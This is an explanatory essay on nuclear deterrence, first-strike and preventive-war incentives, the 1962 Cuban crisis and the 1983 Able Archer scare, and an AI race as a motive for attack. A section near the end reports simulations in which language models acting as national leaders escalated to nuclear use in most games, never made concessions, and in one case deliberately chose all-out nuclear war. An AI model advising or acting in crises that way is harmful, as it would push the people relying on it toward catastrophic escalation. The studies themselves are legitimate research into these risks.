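A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb an attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Submarines that an enemy cannot find are the most reliable way to keep one. If both sides have this capability, neither can save itself by striking first, or gain the kind of advantage Israel gained by bombing Egypt's airfields in 1967. Fear of retaliation may also deter a state from defending its allies, so South Koreans may doubt that the United States would fight for them if North Korea could respond by destroying American cities.

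RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959) recommended dispersing American bombers, keeping some in the air in an emergency and building more protected missiles. Dispersed weapons are harder to control, so it also suggested locks that would open only with a code from a responsible commander. Hermann, writing about the American buildup of the 1980s, added that command systems also need to survive an attack. Even if a country's submarines are safe, a leader who expects an attack to kill him or cut him off from his forces within minutes has a reason to act before it arrives.

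### When waiting may mean losing the weapons

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure is the incentive to use forces before an enemy can destroy them. Suppose a government receives a warning of nuclear attack. If it waits, it loses 1,000 if the attack is real and nothing if the alarm is false. Launching first means nuclear war even if the alarm is false, but it destroys some of the rival's missiles before the rival can fire them.

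If q is the chance that the attack is real, waiting has an expected loss of 1,000q. Launching first is better only when q exceeds 90 percent if it would still bring a loss of 900. If it would limit the loss to 300, q need only exceed 30 percent. A loss of 300 is still a catastrophe, but as Powell pointed out in 1989, a first strike that cannot prevent terrible retaliation may seem the least bad option if war looks likely enough.

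The loss from launching first depends on how many of the rival's missiles survive. Suppose the rival has 100 missiles and each one that gets through does 50 units of damage, up to a maximum of 1,000, so 20 missiles do the full damage.

| Missiles a first strike destroys | Missiles left | Loss from launching first | Chance of attack needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 1,000 | Launching is never better |
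| 82 | 18 | 900 | 90 percent |
| 94 | 6 | 300 | 30 percent |
| 98 | 2 | 100 | 10 percent |

Being able to destroy 80 missiles doesn't help, but being able to destroy 94 lowers the threshold to 30 percent. A modest improvement in accuracy or in tracking mobile launchers can therefore matter a great deal.

Nuclear weapons create dangerous pressure to strike first when a rival's missiles could devastate a country if all were fired, but a first strike could destroy most of them. A country has no nuclear attack to fear from a rival without missiles, and it would gain nothing by striking missiles that were all safe from attack. When both sides have vulnerable missiles, each knows that the other might launch on a 30 percent suspicion of an attack, which makes reciprocal fear worse.

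The prospect of losing its nuclear weapons does not by itself give a state a good reason to fire them. If the enemy's nuclear forces are secure, a state that launches first still loses 1,000 and is no better off than if it had waited. It has a stronger reason to launch if the enemy is about to overthrow its government with conventional forces and a few nuclear strikes on ports and airfields might stop the invasion.

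Secure weapons may also make smaller wars more likely, because governments worry less that a conventional war will become nuclear. Suppose a state would gain 10 from a conventional attack but would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If the risk of nuclear war is 0.5 percent, attacking is worth 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000, or about 5. If vulnerable missiles raise that risk to 3 percent, attacking is worth about −20. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) presents a formal model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons sharply reduces the probability of conventional war.

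### How a suicidal threat can still coerce

If two states can each destroy the other even after being struck first, neither can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose over a limited dispute. Schelling argued that a state can still credibly use brinkmanship, which means raising the risk of a disaster that neither side fully controls.

In the earlier example of critical risk, winning was worth 10 to a state, submission −20 and disaster −1,000. If the disaster is nuclear war, choosing it over submission would be absurd. But sending warships into disputed waters might create a 2 percent risk of nuclear war through accident, panic or disobedience. If this is sure to make the rival give way as long as disaster is avoided, it is worth

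0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2,

which is better than submitting. The rival runs the same 2 percent risk and may decide that the dispute is not worth it.

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, treats this contest as an auction in which states bid risk instead of money. If A will accept at most a 2 percent risk and B at most 5 percent, A backs down at 2 percent and B wins, but both have run a 2 percent risk of destruction. Powell calls the highest risk a state will accept its resolve.

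If both sides know which of them is more resolute, there is no crisis, because the less resolute state would run a risk for nothing. A crisis begins only when each side thinks it may outlast the other, and each revises that estimate as the other holds on. States also tend to stop well short of the most risk they would accept. In one of Powell's examples, each side sees a 50 percent chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent, because going further would make victory more likely but not certain.

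The more resolute side can lose because its decision also depends on what it thinks the other side will do. Suppose one more day of crisis adds a 1 percent risk of nuclear war, and a state plans to back down tomorrow if its rival has not done so. If c is the chance that the rival gives way first, holding on is worth

0.99 × [10c − 20(1 − c)] − 0.01 × 1,000 = 29.7c − 29.8.

The first state does better by holding on than by submitting now if its rival is more than 33 percent likely to give way. For a second state that would lose 50 by submitting, the threshold is only 16 percent. Suppose the first state thinks its rival is 40 percent likely to give way, while the second thinks its rival is 10 percent likely to do so. The first then holds on and the second backs down, even though the second has about twice as much resolve.

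Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) presents a model in which greater resolve can make a state less likely to prevail, though this is not a general rule. Schram and Kenkel (2024) find that in brinkmanship, more resolute states run more risk and do better on average. They also point out that many conflicts of the nuclear era are different. Western support directly helps Ukraine fight Russia, though the war also creates a risk of nuclear accidents.

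A government that fears for its survival has a strong position in brinkmanship. Powell expects that even a small nuclear state can usually deter the United States from overthrowing its government, because that government has much more at stake. Missile defense can weaken this deterrent. In the example with payoffs of 10, −20 and −1,000, resolve is about 3 percent. A defense that prevented 90 percent of the damage would raise it to 30/110, or 27 percent. The defended state would then press harder, and it would be less clear which side was more resolute. Powell finds that this raises the chance of nuclear weapons hitting the United States unless the defense is extremely good, even if the American government knows exactly how well it works.

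A state can also press its rival with conventional forces, but stronger military action tends to be riskier. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015) finds that a challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a conventional threat can coerce a nuclear-armed state only if the challenger has a militarily effective option that would not escalate the conflict further than the challenger wants.

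*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that studies disagree about how nuclear weapons affect the outcome of crises because nuclear crises may not all follow one pattern. In *Perfect Deterrence* (2000), Zagare and Kilgour reject the idea that such destructive weapons need a theory of their own. They note that Norman Angell argued shortly before the First World War that modern war had become too expensive to be worth fighting.

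### How war can become nuclear without a plan

Brinkmanship works only if a crisis can get out of control. In *Back to the Brink*, Sweijs, Usanov and Rutten (2016) distinguish deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. Escalation is inadvertent when a state takes a step on purpose but does not foresee how serious its enemy will think it is, and accidental when nobody meant to take the step. They think threats of punishment help mainly against deliberate escalation.

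An attack on dual-use forces, which serve both nuclear and conventional purposes, can cause inadvertent escalation. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either kind of warhead. An enemy that bombed DF-26 launchers to win a conventional war might also destroy part of China's nuclear force. Attacks on radars, satellites or command centers can look like preparation for a nuclear strike, and they deprive the victim of equipment it needs to tell whether one is coming. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a 2025 article, models states that choose to fight a conventional war even though it could become nuclear in ways like these.

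A state that fears losing its missiles may plan to launch on warning, firing them after its sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is 1 in 10,000. The warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in a thousand. If the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 9 percent. In a crisis, the government might put the chance of an attack that night at 1 in 100. The same alarm would then mean a 91 percent chance of attack, enough to justify launching even if launching reduced the expected loss only from 1,000 to 900.

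The pressure to strike first depends heavily on the government's initial estimate of how likely an attack is, which may be badly wrong. In November 1979, a training scenario running by mistake on an American warning computer made it look as if the Soviet Union had launched a massive attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. Waiting for that check might have been harder at the height of a crisis.

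Leaders who fear losing contact with their forces can delegate authority to fire. This makes retaliation more certain but also gives more people a chance to make a mistake. If 100 officers can each launch a weapon, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of doing so wrongly during a crisis, the chance of at least one wrongful launch is almost 10 percent.

### Cuba in 1962

In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion and offset the United States' much larger arsenal. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles.

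Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, had his own stake in the missile crisis, though accounts often treat it as a game between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Suppose Khrushchev valued keeping the missiles at 10, withdrawing them in return for a promise not to invade Cuba at −10, and nuclear war at −1,000. His critical risk, the highest chance of war he would accept rather than back down, would be 20/1,010, or about 2 percent. Castro did not trust American promises and expected an invasion that would end his government. If he valued backing down at −900 and the other outcomes as Khrushchev did, his critical risk would be 910/1,010, or about 90 percent. The two allies could therefore want opposite things at the same risk of war.

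On the night of 26 October, Castro wrote to Khrushchev that an American attack was almost inevitable within one to three days. If the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must not give them the chance to launch the first nuclear strike. Khrushchev took this as a proposal to strike first and replied that such a strike would have started a thermonuclear war. Castro objected that he had meant a response to an invasion under way, not a surprise attack. Even by his own account, he was asking the Soviet Union to turn a conventional invasion into a nuclear war.

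Castro could also raise the risk himself. On 27 October his antiaircraft guns fired at low-flying American planes. That day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval, killing the pilot. Suppose Khrushchev was willing to accept a total risk of 2 percent. If the blockade carried a 1 percent risk, and Cuban gunners and his own officers added another 2 percent, the total would exceed his limit and give him a reason to settle. Castro's letter reached Moscow around the time Khrushchev was deciding to withdraw the missiles, so it is hard to know how much it influenced him.

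The United States did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had nearly 100 tactical nuclear warheads, in addition to those for the longer-range missiles that had started the crisis. Moscow ordered its commander not to use any nuclear weapons without permission, but the tactical weapons had no locks to enforce this. These warheads made an American invasion far more dangerous, but they gave Kennedy no extra reason to avoid one because a risk deters only if the other side knows about it.

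Another hidden danger was at sea, where American destroyers dropped small practice charges on 27 October to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The destroyers' crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board B-59, later said the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, before Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer, helped calm him. Others who served on the Soviet submarines question Orlov's account. Arkhipov himself said the most dangerous moment came after B-59 surfaced, when American aircraft flew low, fired their guns nearby and dropped flares. It is unclear how close the crew came to firing, but nobody in Washington or Moscow had chosen to take that risk.

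On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in exchange for a public American promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy also secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. This bargain between two players ended the immediate danger, but Castro, the third player, could still obstruct the settlement. He had learned of it from the news and was furious that nobody had consulted him. He refused to let inspectors into Cuba and demanded that the United States lift its economic embargo and give up its naval base at Guantánamo Bay. In November a Soviet envoy had to persuade him to accept the removal of Soviet bombers and told him the tactical nuclear weapons would leave too.

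Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's findings that American officials thought nuclear war could begin without either side deciding to start one, accepted some risk of this, and used that risk to influence Soviet choices. This is strong evidence that brinkmanship describes part of what happened. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) put numbers into a brinkmanship model of the crisis and conclude that the two sides came very close to the brink. Exactly how close depends on how much the leaders valued each outcome, which nobody can measure. They also explain that a threat should be no larger than necessary because it may fail or someone may carry it out by accident.

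### Did Soviet leaders fear an attack in 1983?

In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which its headquarters practiced the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet targets within minutes. Since 1981 Soviet intelligence had also been looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, in an operation called RYaN.

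On 26 September a Soviet satellite system reported several American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

There is good evidence that Able Archer caused some alarm. During the exercise, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland prepared aircraft for nuclear missions. Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer secretly working for Britain, reported that Moscow was afraid. An American presidential advisory board concluded in a 1990 report that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

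Others doubt that Soviet leaders expected an attack. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Warsaw Pact records show no panic and that Soviet intelligence understood Able Archer was an exercise. RYaN's reports are also poor evidence of what its officers believed, because Moscow told them to report even warning signs they thought were harmless. Some units may have taken precautions that the top leaders did not consider urgent.

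The Soviet Union's decision not to attack does not show that its leaders thought an American attack was unlikely. Suppose they expected a loss of 1,000 if the United States struck first, 300 if they struck first, and zero if neither side struck. Their restraint would then suggest that they put the chance of an American attack below 30 percent. But American submarines could have retaliated after any Soviet first strike. If that raised the expected loss from striking first to 900, Soviet leaders could have seen an 80 percent chance of attack and still waited.

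### Three nuclear rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on their nuclear forces in the late 1960s. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and required inspections, although inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two countries had no binding agreement to do so when the treaty ended.

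China never joined the treaty. The Pentagon estimated in December 2025 that China's stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024 but would exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. The United States and Russia each have around 4,000 in their military stockpiles. China has refused to discuss joint limits with them while its arsenal is so much smaller.

Three states cannot each have as many warheads as their two rivals combined. If A has as many as B and C together, and B has as many as A and C together, C must have none. A race for that goal would have no stopping point. But suppose each state wants only to have 200 warheads left after an attack, and its two rivals together could destroy 80 percent of its force. Each then needs 1,000 warheads, and all three can have that many.

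This difference is at the center of the American debate. In 2023 a bipartisan congressional commission warned that the United States had to be ready to deter Russia and China at the same time, and that its planned forces might not be enough. One worry is that after a nuclear war with one rival, the United States would have too few weapons left to deter the other. The commission also wanted American forces to be able to destroy enemy weapons, so it thought those forces had to grow as the number of enemy weapons increased.

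The nuclear policy scholars Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter replied that the existing American arsenal could deter both Russia and China. Roughly half of America's deployed warheads are on submarines, which neither country can reliably find at sea. The scholars argued that planning to destroy every new Chinese missile silo would encourage China to build more and give it a reason to launch early in a crisis.

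China may be expanding its arsenal because it fears it no longer has a secure second-strike capability. American conventional missiles could destroy some of its launchers, and missile defenses might intercept some of the missiles that survive. President Trump's planned Golden Dome defense system adds to that concern. China could also use a larger arsenal to deter the United States from intervening if it attacked Taiwan with conventional forces. Both motives would lead China to build many of the same weapons, so it is impossible to tell from the number of silos alone which matters more.

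The Pentagon says China is developing the ability to launch on warning. This would make its missiles harder to destroy on the ground but also make a false alarm more dangerous. Russia could also mistake an American missile attack on China for an attack on itself, because American land-based missiles heading for China would probably fly over Russian territory.

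## What do past wars and experiments show about fear as a cause of attack?

No state has launched a nuclear first strike on a nuclear-armed rival. The evidence on whether fear makes states attack therefore comes from other wars, from games that students play for small sums of money and, more recently, from simulated crises between language models.

### Counting wars that began from fear

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Reiter looked for preemptive wars among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980. He counted a war as preemptive only if the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. He found three, less than 5 percent of the total: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Six-Day War. In all three, the attacker had other motives too. Reiter thinks states often hold back because striking first would hurt them politically, which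 fits Nasser's decision to wait in 1967.

Counts of preventive wars are much higher. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. In *Destined for War* (2017), Graham Allison examined 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one and found that 12 ended in war.

These counts differ partly because they measure different things. Reiter required evidence that the attacker feared being attacked soon, while Taylor meant a longer-term fear of decline. Allison counted any war that followed a challenge, whatever the attacker's motive. He also chose the 16 cases, so if he missed challenges that ended without war, 12 out of 16 overstates the danger.

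The First World War counts toward all three totals, for different reasons. Reiter classifies it as preemptive and Taylor as preventive. Allison includes it because Germany was the rising power and Britain the ruling one, although German leaders in 1914 were worried about their own decline relative to Russia.

Another problem is that a successful preventive war stops the shift in power that caused it, so a researcher who looks for wars that accompany actual shifts will miss some of the wars that fit the theory best. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson tried to avoid this in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) by estimating the shifts states could have expected. They found that war was more likely when the expected shift was larger. This is better evidence for the theory than Taylor's or Allison's totals, but it depends on how closely the estimates match what leaders expected.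 In 1941, for example, Japan's leaders were watching their oil stocks and the number of aircraft in the Philippines, which a broad measure of national power would miss.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied attacks on the nuclear programs of states without nuclear weapons between 1941 and 2000. They also included attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out, such as a US strike on China's program in the early 1960s and an Indian strike on Pakistan's in the 1980s. Most of the actual attacks came during ongoing wars, so Israel's raid on Osirak was unusual.

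Governments were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a nuclear program if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two states had very different foreign policy interests. Fuhrmann and Kreps take these as signs of how threatening the target would seem with nuclear weapons. That makes sense, but a government may also have other reasons to attack an old enemy, so the pattern does not show whether the motive was fear or hostility.

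### When fear leaves no war to count

Preemptive wars can be rare even if fear of attack is a powerful cause of war. Suppose leaders strongly fear a surprise attack in 20 of 1,000 crises, and 5 of those 20 lead to war, as do 49 of the other 980. Fear then accounts for only 5 of the 54 wars, or about 9 percent. But 25 percent of the crises with strong fear end in war, compared with 5 percent of the others, so fear makes war five times as likely. Researchers could not see this from a list of wars alone, because it leaves out the crises that ended peacefully.

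Fear can also change what states do without causing a war, and Reiter's list doesn't include such cases. In Debs and Monteiro's game, the threat of attack can deter a rival from arming. A state that fears an attack may also make concessions, or put its missiles on submarines so that a first strike against them would be pointless.

This argument becomes untestable if every war is taken to show that fear is powerful and every peaceful year to show that it deters. Researchers need other evidence, such as records of leaders discussing an attack, or programs that a state gave up after a threat. Fuhrmann and Kreps provide some of this by including attacks that governments only considered. Reiter's finding still counts against the view that first-strike advantages regularly push states into war. Such advantages have been common since 1816, so he should have found far more than three cases if they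 were usually enough to cause an attack.

### Why nobody can say which crisis will become a war

Even a correct theory of war may not let researchers predict particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) starts from Fearon's finding that states with full information and reliable promises would settle. If a state could see that its opponent would fight rather than accept a certain offer, it would improve the offer. War therefore results from what the state could not see, and researchers usually cannot see that either. Gartzke compares such a state to an archer who adjusts his aim for everything he can observe but still misses by an amount he cannot foresee.

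In Gartzke's example, two states divide $100, and each has an even chance of winning a war that would give the winner everything. Fighting would cost A $20 and B anywhere from nothing to $50, with every amount equally likely. Only B knows its own cost. Gartzke concludes that A should make a demand that B would barely accept if its cost were average, so that war and peace are equally likely. He infers that researchers could predict which crises become wars about as accurately as a coin toss would.

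With these numbers, A's best demand carries a 30 percent risk of war, not even odds. If A demanded $75, the average B would be indifferent between accepting and fighting. Half of all possible opponents would accept and the other half would fight, so the demand is worth 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 30 = $52.50 to A. If A demands $65, B fights only if its costs are below $15, which is 30 percent likely, so the demand is worth 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 30 = $54.50. If fighting would cost A $30 instead of $20, its best demand would fall to $60 and the risk to 20 percent. Researchers who knew A's costs could therefore predict how often such crises end in war, but not which ones, because that depends on B's costs, which only B knows.

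Gartzke argues that every set of wars has a "shadow sample" of crises with the same conditions that ended peacefully. A single case such as July 1914 can show whether leaders feared decline and misjudged each other, as in the models, but not that these conditions had to lead to war. A similar crisis that ended peacefully would not refute the models either. Gartzke therefore prefers large samples that include peaceful cases. He expects the theory to be better at identifying states that will not fight, because they have no serious dispute or no means of fighting.

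His argument depends on leaders' beliefs being right on average. If leaders repeatedly make the same mistake, such as taking too many risks to avoid a loss, an outsider who knows about it might predict wars better than they can.

Gartzke also expects wars caused by commitment problems to be rare. If A attacks because B is about to become stronger, it is unclear how fighting would make either side's promises more reliable. If the attack cripples B, A becomes the state that cannot reliably promise restraint. Such a war might continue until one side could no longer fight, and leaders who foresaw this would usually prefer even a bad settlement.

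Part of this problem does not arise in Powell's model, because the winner eliminates the loser and has nobody left to make promises to. But his condition for patient states also supports Gartzke's expectation. If a fight to the finish destroys half of the stakes, only a shift in power of more than 100 percentage points could cause it, which is impossible. A short raid that stops the shift destroys much less, which may be why Osirak is easier to explain as prevention than a long war would be.

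### Experiments with people

In a laboratory, researchers can set the size of a power shift and see how people respond. They can also test predictions that are hard to check against history, such as the earlier one that patience makes preventive war more likely. Dustin Tingley tested this in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) with a bargaining game that had no fixed last round. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports that he found more preventive wars when players had reason to give the future more weight.

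Quek (2013), in *Rationalist Causes of War*, compared Fearon's two main explanations in randomized experiments. Commitment problems strongly increased conflict. Enforcing a bargain reduced it, whether the enforcement came from outside, from the players themselves or as an unintended side effect. Private information had no clear effect, which counts against Fearon's other explanation. But private information should lead to war only if the odds make a low offer worth the gamble, as in the earlier example of a hidden army. Quek also found that wars in East Asia since 1900 largely agreed with his experimental results.

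Abbink and colleagues recruited 470 people from a student pool in Nanjing, China. The main experiment had 230 participants, who earned the equivalent of $9.90 on average. They played 20 rounds of up to two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each stage. A rising player offered a split, and a declining player accepted it or attacked. An attack cost both players 5 tokens, ended the round and gave the winner all 20. The declining player had an 80 percent chance of winning in the first stage and a 30 percent chance in the second. The rising player could not attack, so the declining player had no reason to fear being attacked first.

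Attacking in the first stage was worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average to the declining player. The rising player could offer at most 10 tokens in that stage and could not be held to a promise about the second, so a declining player who cared only about average earnings should always have attacked. When the researchers lowered the declining player's chance of winning in the first stage to 70 percent, attacking was worth only 9 tokens, and an offer of 9 or 10 should have prevented an attack. The table shows how often declining players attacked in the first stage.

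| Version of the game | Theory predicts | First-stage attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with an 80 percent chance of winning | War | 56.6 percent |
| A 70 percent chance of winning | Peace | 41.0 percent |
| The rising player must keep its promise | Peace | 44.3 percent |
| Players can exchange messages first | War | 28.9 percent |
| Same partner and roles in every round | War | 37.4 percent |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | Peace | 26.8 percent |
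| Fighting costs 1 token | War | 71.8 percent |

The larger power shift raised the attack rate by about 16 percentage points, far less than the jump from 0 to 100 percent that the theory predicts. But in the baseline game, war was worth only one token (about three US cents) more than the best possible offer. When Abbink and colleagues changed the cost of fighting instead, the value of attacking ranged from 7 to 15 tokens and the attack rate from 27 to 72 percent.

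Declining players ignored what their rivals said they would offer in the second stage. They were right to, because the average second-stage offer in the baseline game was less than half a token out of 10. This is good evidence for the commitment problem, since the players had very little private information that could also explain their behavior.

Other results fit the theory less well. Forcing rising players to keep their promises reduced attacks only to 44 percent, partly because they promised too little in 42 percent of rounds. Non-binding messages reduced attacks more. Many pairs used them to agree on an equal split, either by dividing the tokens evenly in each stage or by giving the declining player everything in the first stage and nothing in the second. Fairness also mattered. When fighting was expensive, an offer of 7 tokens should have been enough, but declining players often punished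 offers below 10. Once rising players learned to offer 10, attacks almost disappeared.

Other experiments deal with fear of a first strike. In *Preemptive Strike* (2013), Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi had pairs of players decide whether to attack each other in a game played for money. An attack cost the attacker a little, cost the victim much more and left the victim unable to strike back. If neither player attacked, both kept all their money, so a player had nothing to gain by attacking a partner who would have waited. Many players attacked when their partner could attack them, and far fewer did when their partner could not. The difference suggests they acted out of fear rather than spite or greed, as in Schelling's story of the homeowner and the burglar.

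None of these experiments can reproduce a threat to survival. A student who lost a war in Nanjing received five new tokens and played again, but a state that loses its independence cannot simply start over. Fear of such a loss can make a government either bolder or more cautious. Students can also treat 20 small wars as bets that will roughly average out. They had no generals, voters or political rivals to satisfy. The experiments can therefore help show whether a larger power shift or a costlier war changes behavior in the expected direction, but the percentages don't measure how often real states would attack.

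### Language models as leaders

Researchers have also put language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in the role of national leaders. These tests show how particular models play a game, or how they might behave as advisers, but they are not evidence of what states do.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early test of this kind by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Much newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Lamparth's team found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts, according to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

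Payne's own tournament had 21 games and no human players. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Some nuclear moves also escalated further by accident, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

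At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, usually against military targets. After one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

The largest change came with deadlines. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, though half ended well before then because one side had already won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. With one, it won six of eight and used nuclear weapons in every game. Its typical highest level of escalation rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to threatening enemy cities.

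Much of this happened as defeat approached. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns before ordering several nuclear strikes on military targets, which the accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war. The tournament produced all-out nuclear war three times, always in games with deadlines, and only Gemini chose it deliberately.

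This looks like Downs and Rocke's gamble for resurrection by a leader who is about to lose anyway. The scoring may explain part of it. If a game counts only victory and defeat, losing quietly is no better than losing in a nuclear war. Submission is then as bad as disaster in the formula for critical risk, so the player should accept any risk rather than submit.

The rules also rewarded escalation directly. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference, so a concession usually meant losing territory. This makes the absence of concessions less surprising, though it does not explain why the models never made even a symbolic one.

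Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the stories that came with them, because all the games about a feared first strike or the survival of a government had deadlines. In the first-strike games, each side read that it faced "total annihilation" if it hesitated, so a model that attacked may simply have been following the instructions. The same doubt applies to his finding that models reasoned about closing windows of opportunity in every game about a shift in power. One reason Claude gave for acting quickly was the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again.

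*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers many more situations, but only one decision in each. It gave 15 models 1,535 short scenarios about risks from AI, including military ones. Most were versions of standard games, and each model played against a copy of itself. Overall, the models reached the best joint outcome 61 percent of the time. They reached it 47 percent of the time in prisoner's dilemmas, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does; 57 percent in stag hunts, where the only reason not to cooperate is fear or doubt about the other side; and 77 percent in games of chicken, where each side wants the other to back down but the worst outcome follows if neither does.

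The models differed widely around these averages. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best joint outcome 98 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent. GPT-5.2 reached it in 59 percent of prisoner's dilemmas but only 31 percent of stag hunts, the opposite of what the incentives would suggest. Gemini 3 Flash fitted the theory much better, with 18 percent in prisoner's dilemmas and 85 percent in stag hunts, so no single account of how AI responds to fear could cover both it and GPT-5.2.

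Wording also affected how often the models cooperated. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models defected about 91 percent of the time. Even adding numbers to the full story made most of them less cooperative. An official who asked one of these models for advice in a crisis might therefore get a more aggressive answer if they described the choice as a table of payoffs instead of describing the people and countries involved.

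## Does competition over advanced AI create a motive for preventive attack?

Some strategists expect that more capable successors to the language models in those simulated crises could give real governments a reason to attack each other. They are mainly concerned about superintelligent AI, which does not exist yet and would far exceed humans at almost all cognitive tasks. The first state to build it might use it to design weapons, break into rivals' computer networks and speed up its own research. That state might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its preferred outcomes on all other states and keep doing so.

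A rival that expected this would see an existential threat even if no army was moving toward its borders. It also could not rely on promises of restraint, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage could break them without being punished.

The shift in power might also be fast and hard to see. In 1941 Japan's leaders could count the aircraft arriving in the Philippines month by month. AI that helped design its own successors might improve much faster than that buildup. Satellite photographs of a data center, a building full of computers where companies train and run AI models, cannot show what the computers are doing.

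Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about which part of the race is most dangerous. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Sarah Kreps worries most about a long period before AGI arrives, when states would have to guess at each other's capabilities and intentions, and she thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. He also warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent.

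### How large would the shift have to be?

Suppose states A and B are evenly matched today, but A is about to develop superintelligent AI, which would raise its chance of winning a war from 50 to 95 percent. The shift, Δ, is 0.45. Under the condition for patient states derived earlier, B attacks if Δ(1 − d) is greater than d, the fraction of the stakes that war destroys. Here that means

d < 0.45/1.45, or about 0.31.

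B therefore fights only if war would destroy less than about 31 percent of the stakes. But this assumes B is certain the shift is coming. If B thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the advantage is real, the expected shift is 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09, and the limit falls to 0.09/1.09, or about 8 percent. Most wars between great powers would destroy more than that. If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, B attacks only if it is at least 56 percent sure the advantage is real.

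These limits may be too low, because the model assumes that a war after the shift would still be destructive. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might win with almost no losses. If a later war destroyed nothing, A could demand 95 percent of the benefits every year, leaving B with 5 percent. War now gives B 0.5 × (1 − d), so B would attack if that war destroyed less than 90 percent of the stakes. But if B thinks the advantage is only 20 percent likely to be real, the limit is still only 10 percent. B's confidence in the forecast therefore affects the limit far more than A's losses in a later war do.

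The model also fits less well when survival is at stake. It measures every outcome as a share of the benefits, but a government that cares only about keeping its state independent would compare its chances of survival, regardless of how much territory a war would destroy. If B has a 50 percent chance of surviving a war now, it should attack only if it thinks it is more than 50 percent likely to lose its independence by waiting. If the war would become nuclear and leave B only a 10 percent chance of survival, that threshold rises to 90 percent.

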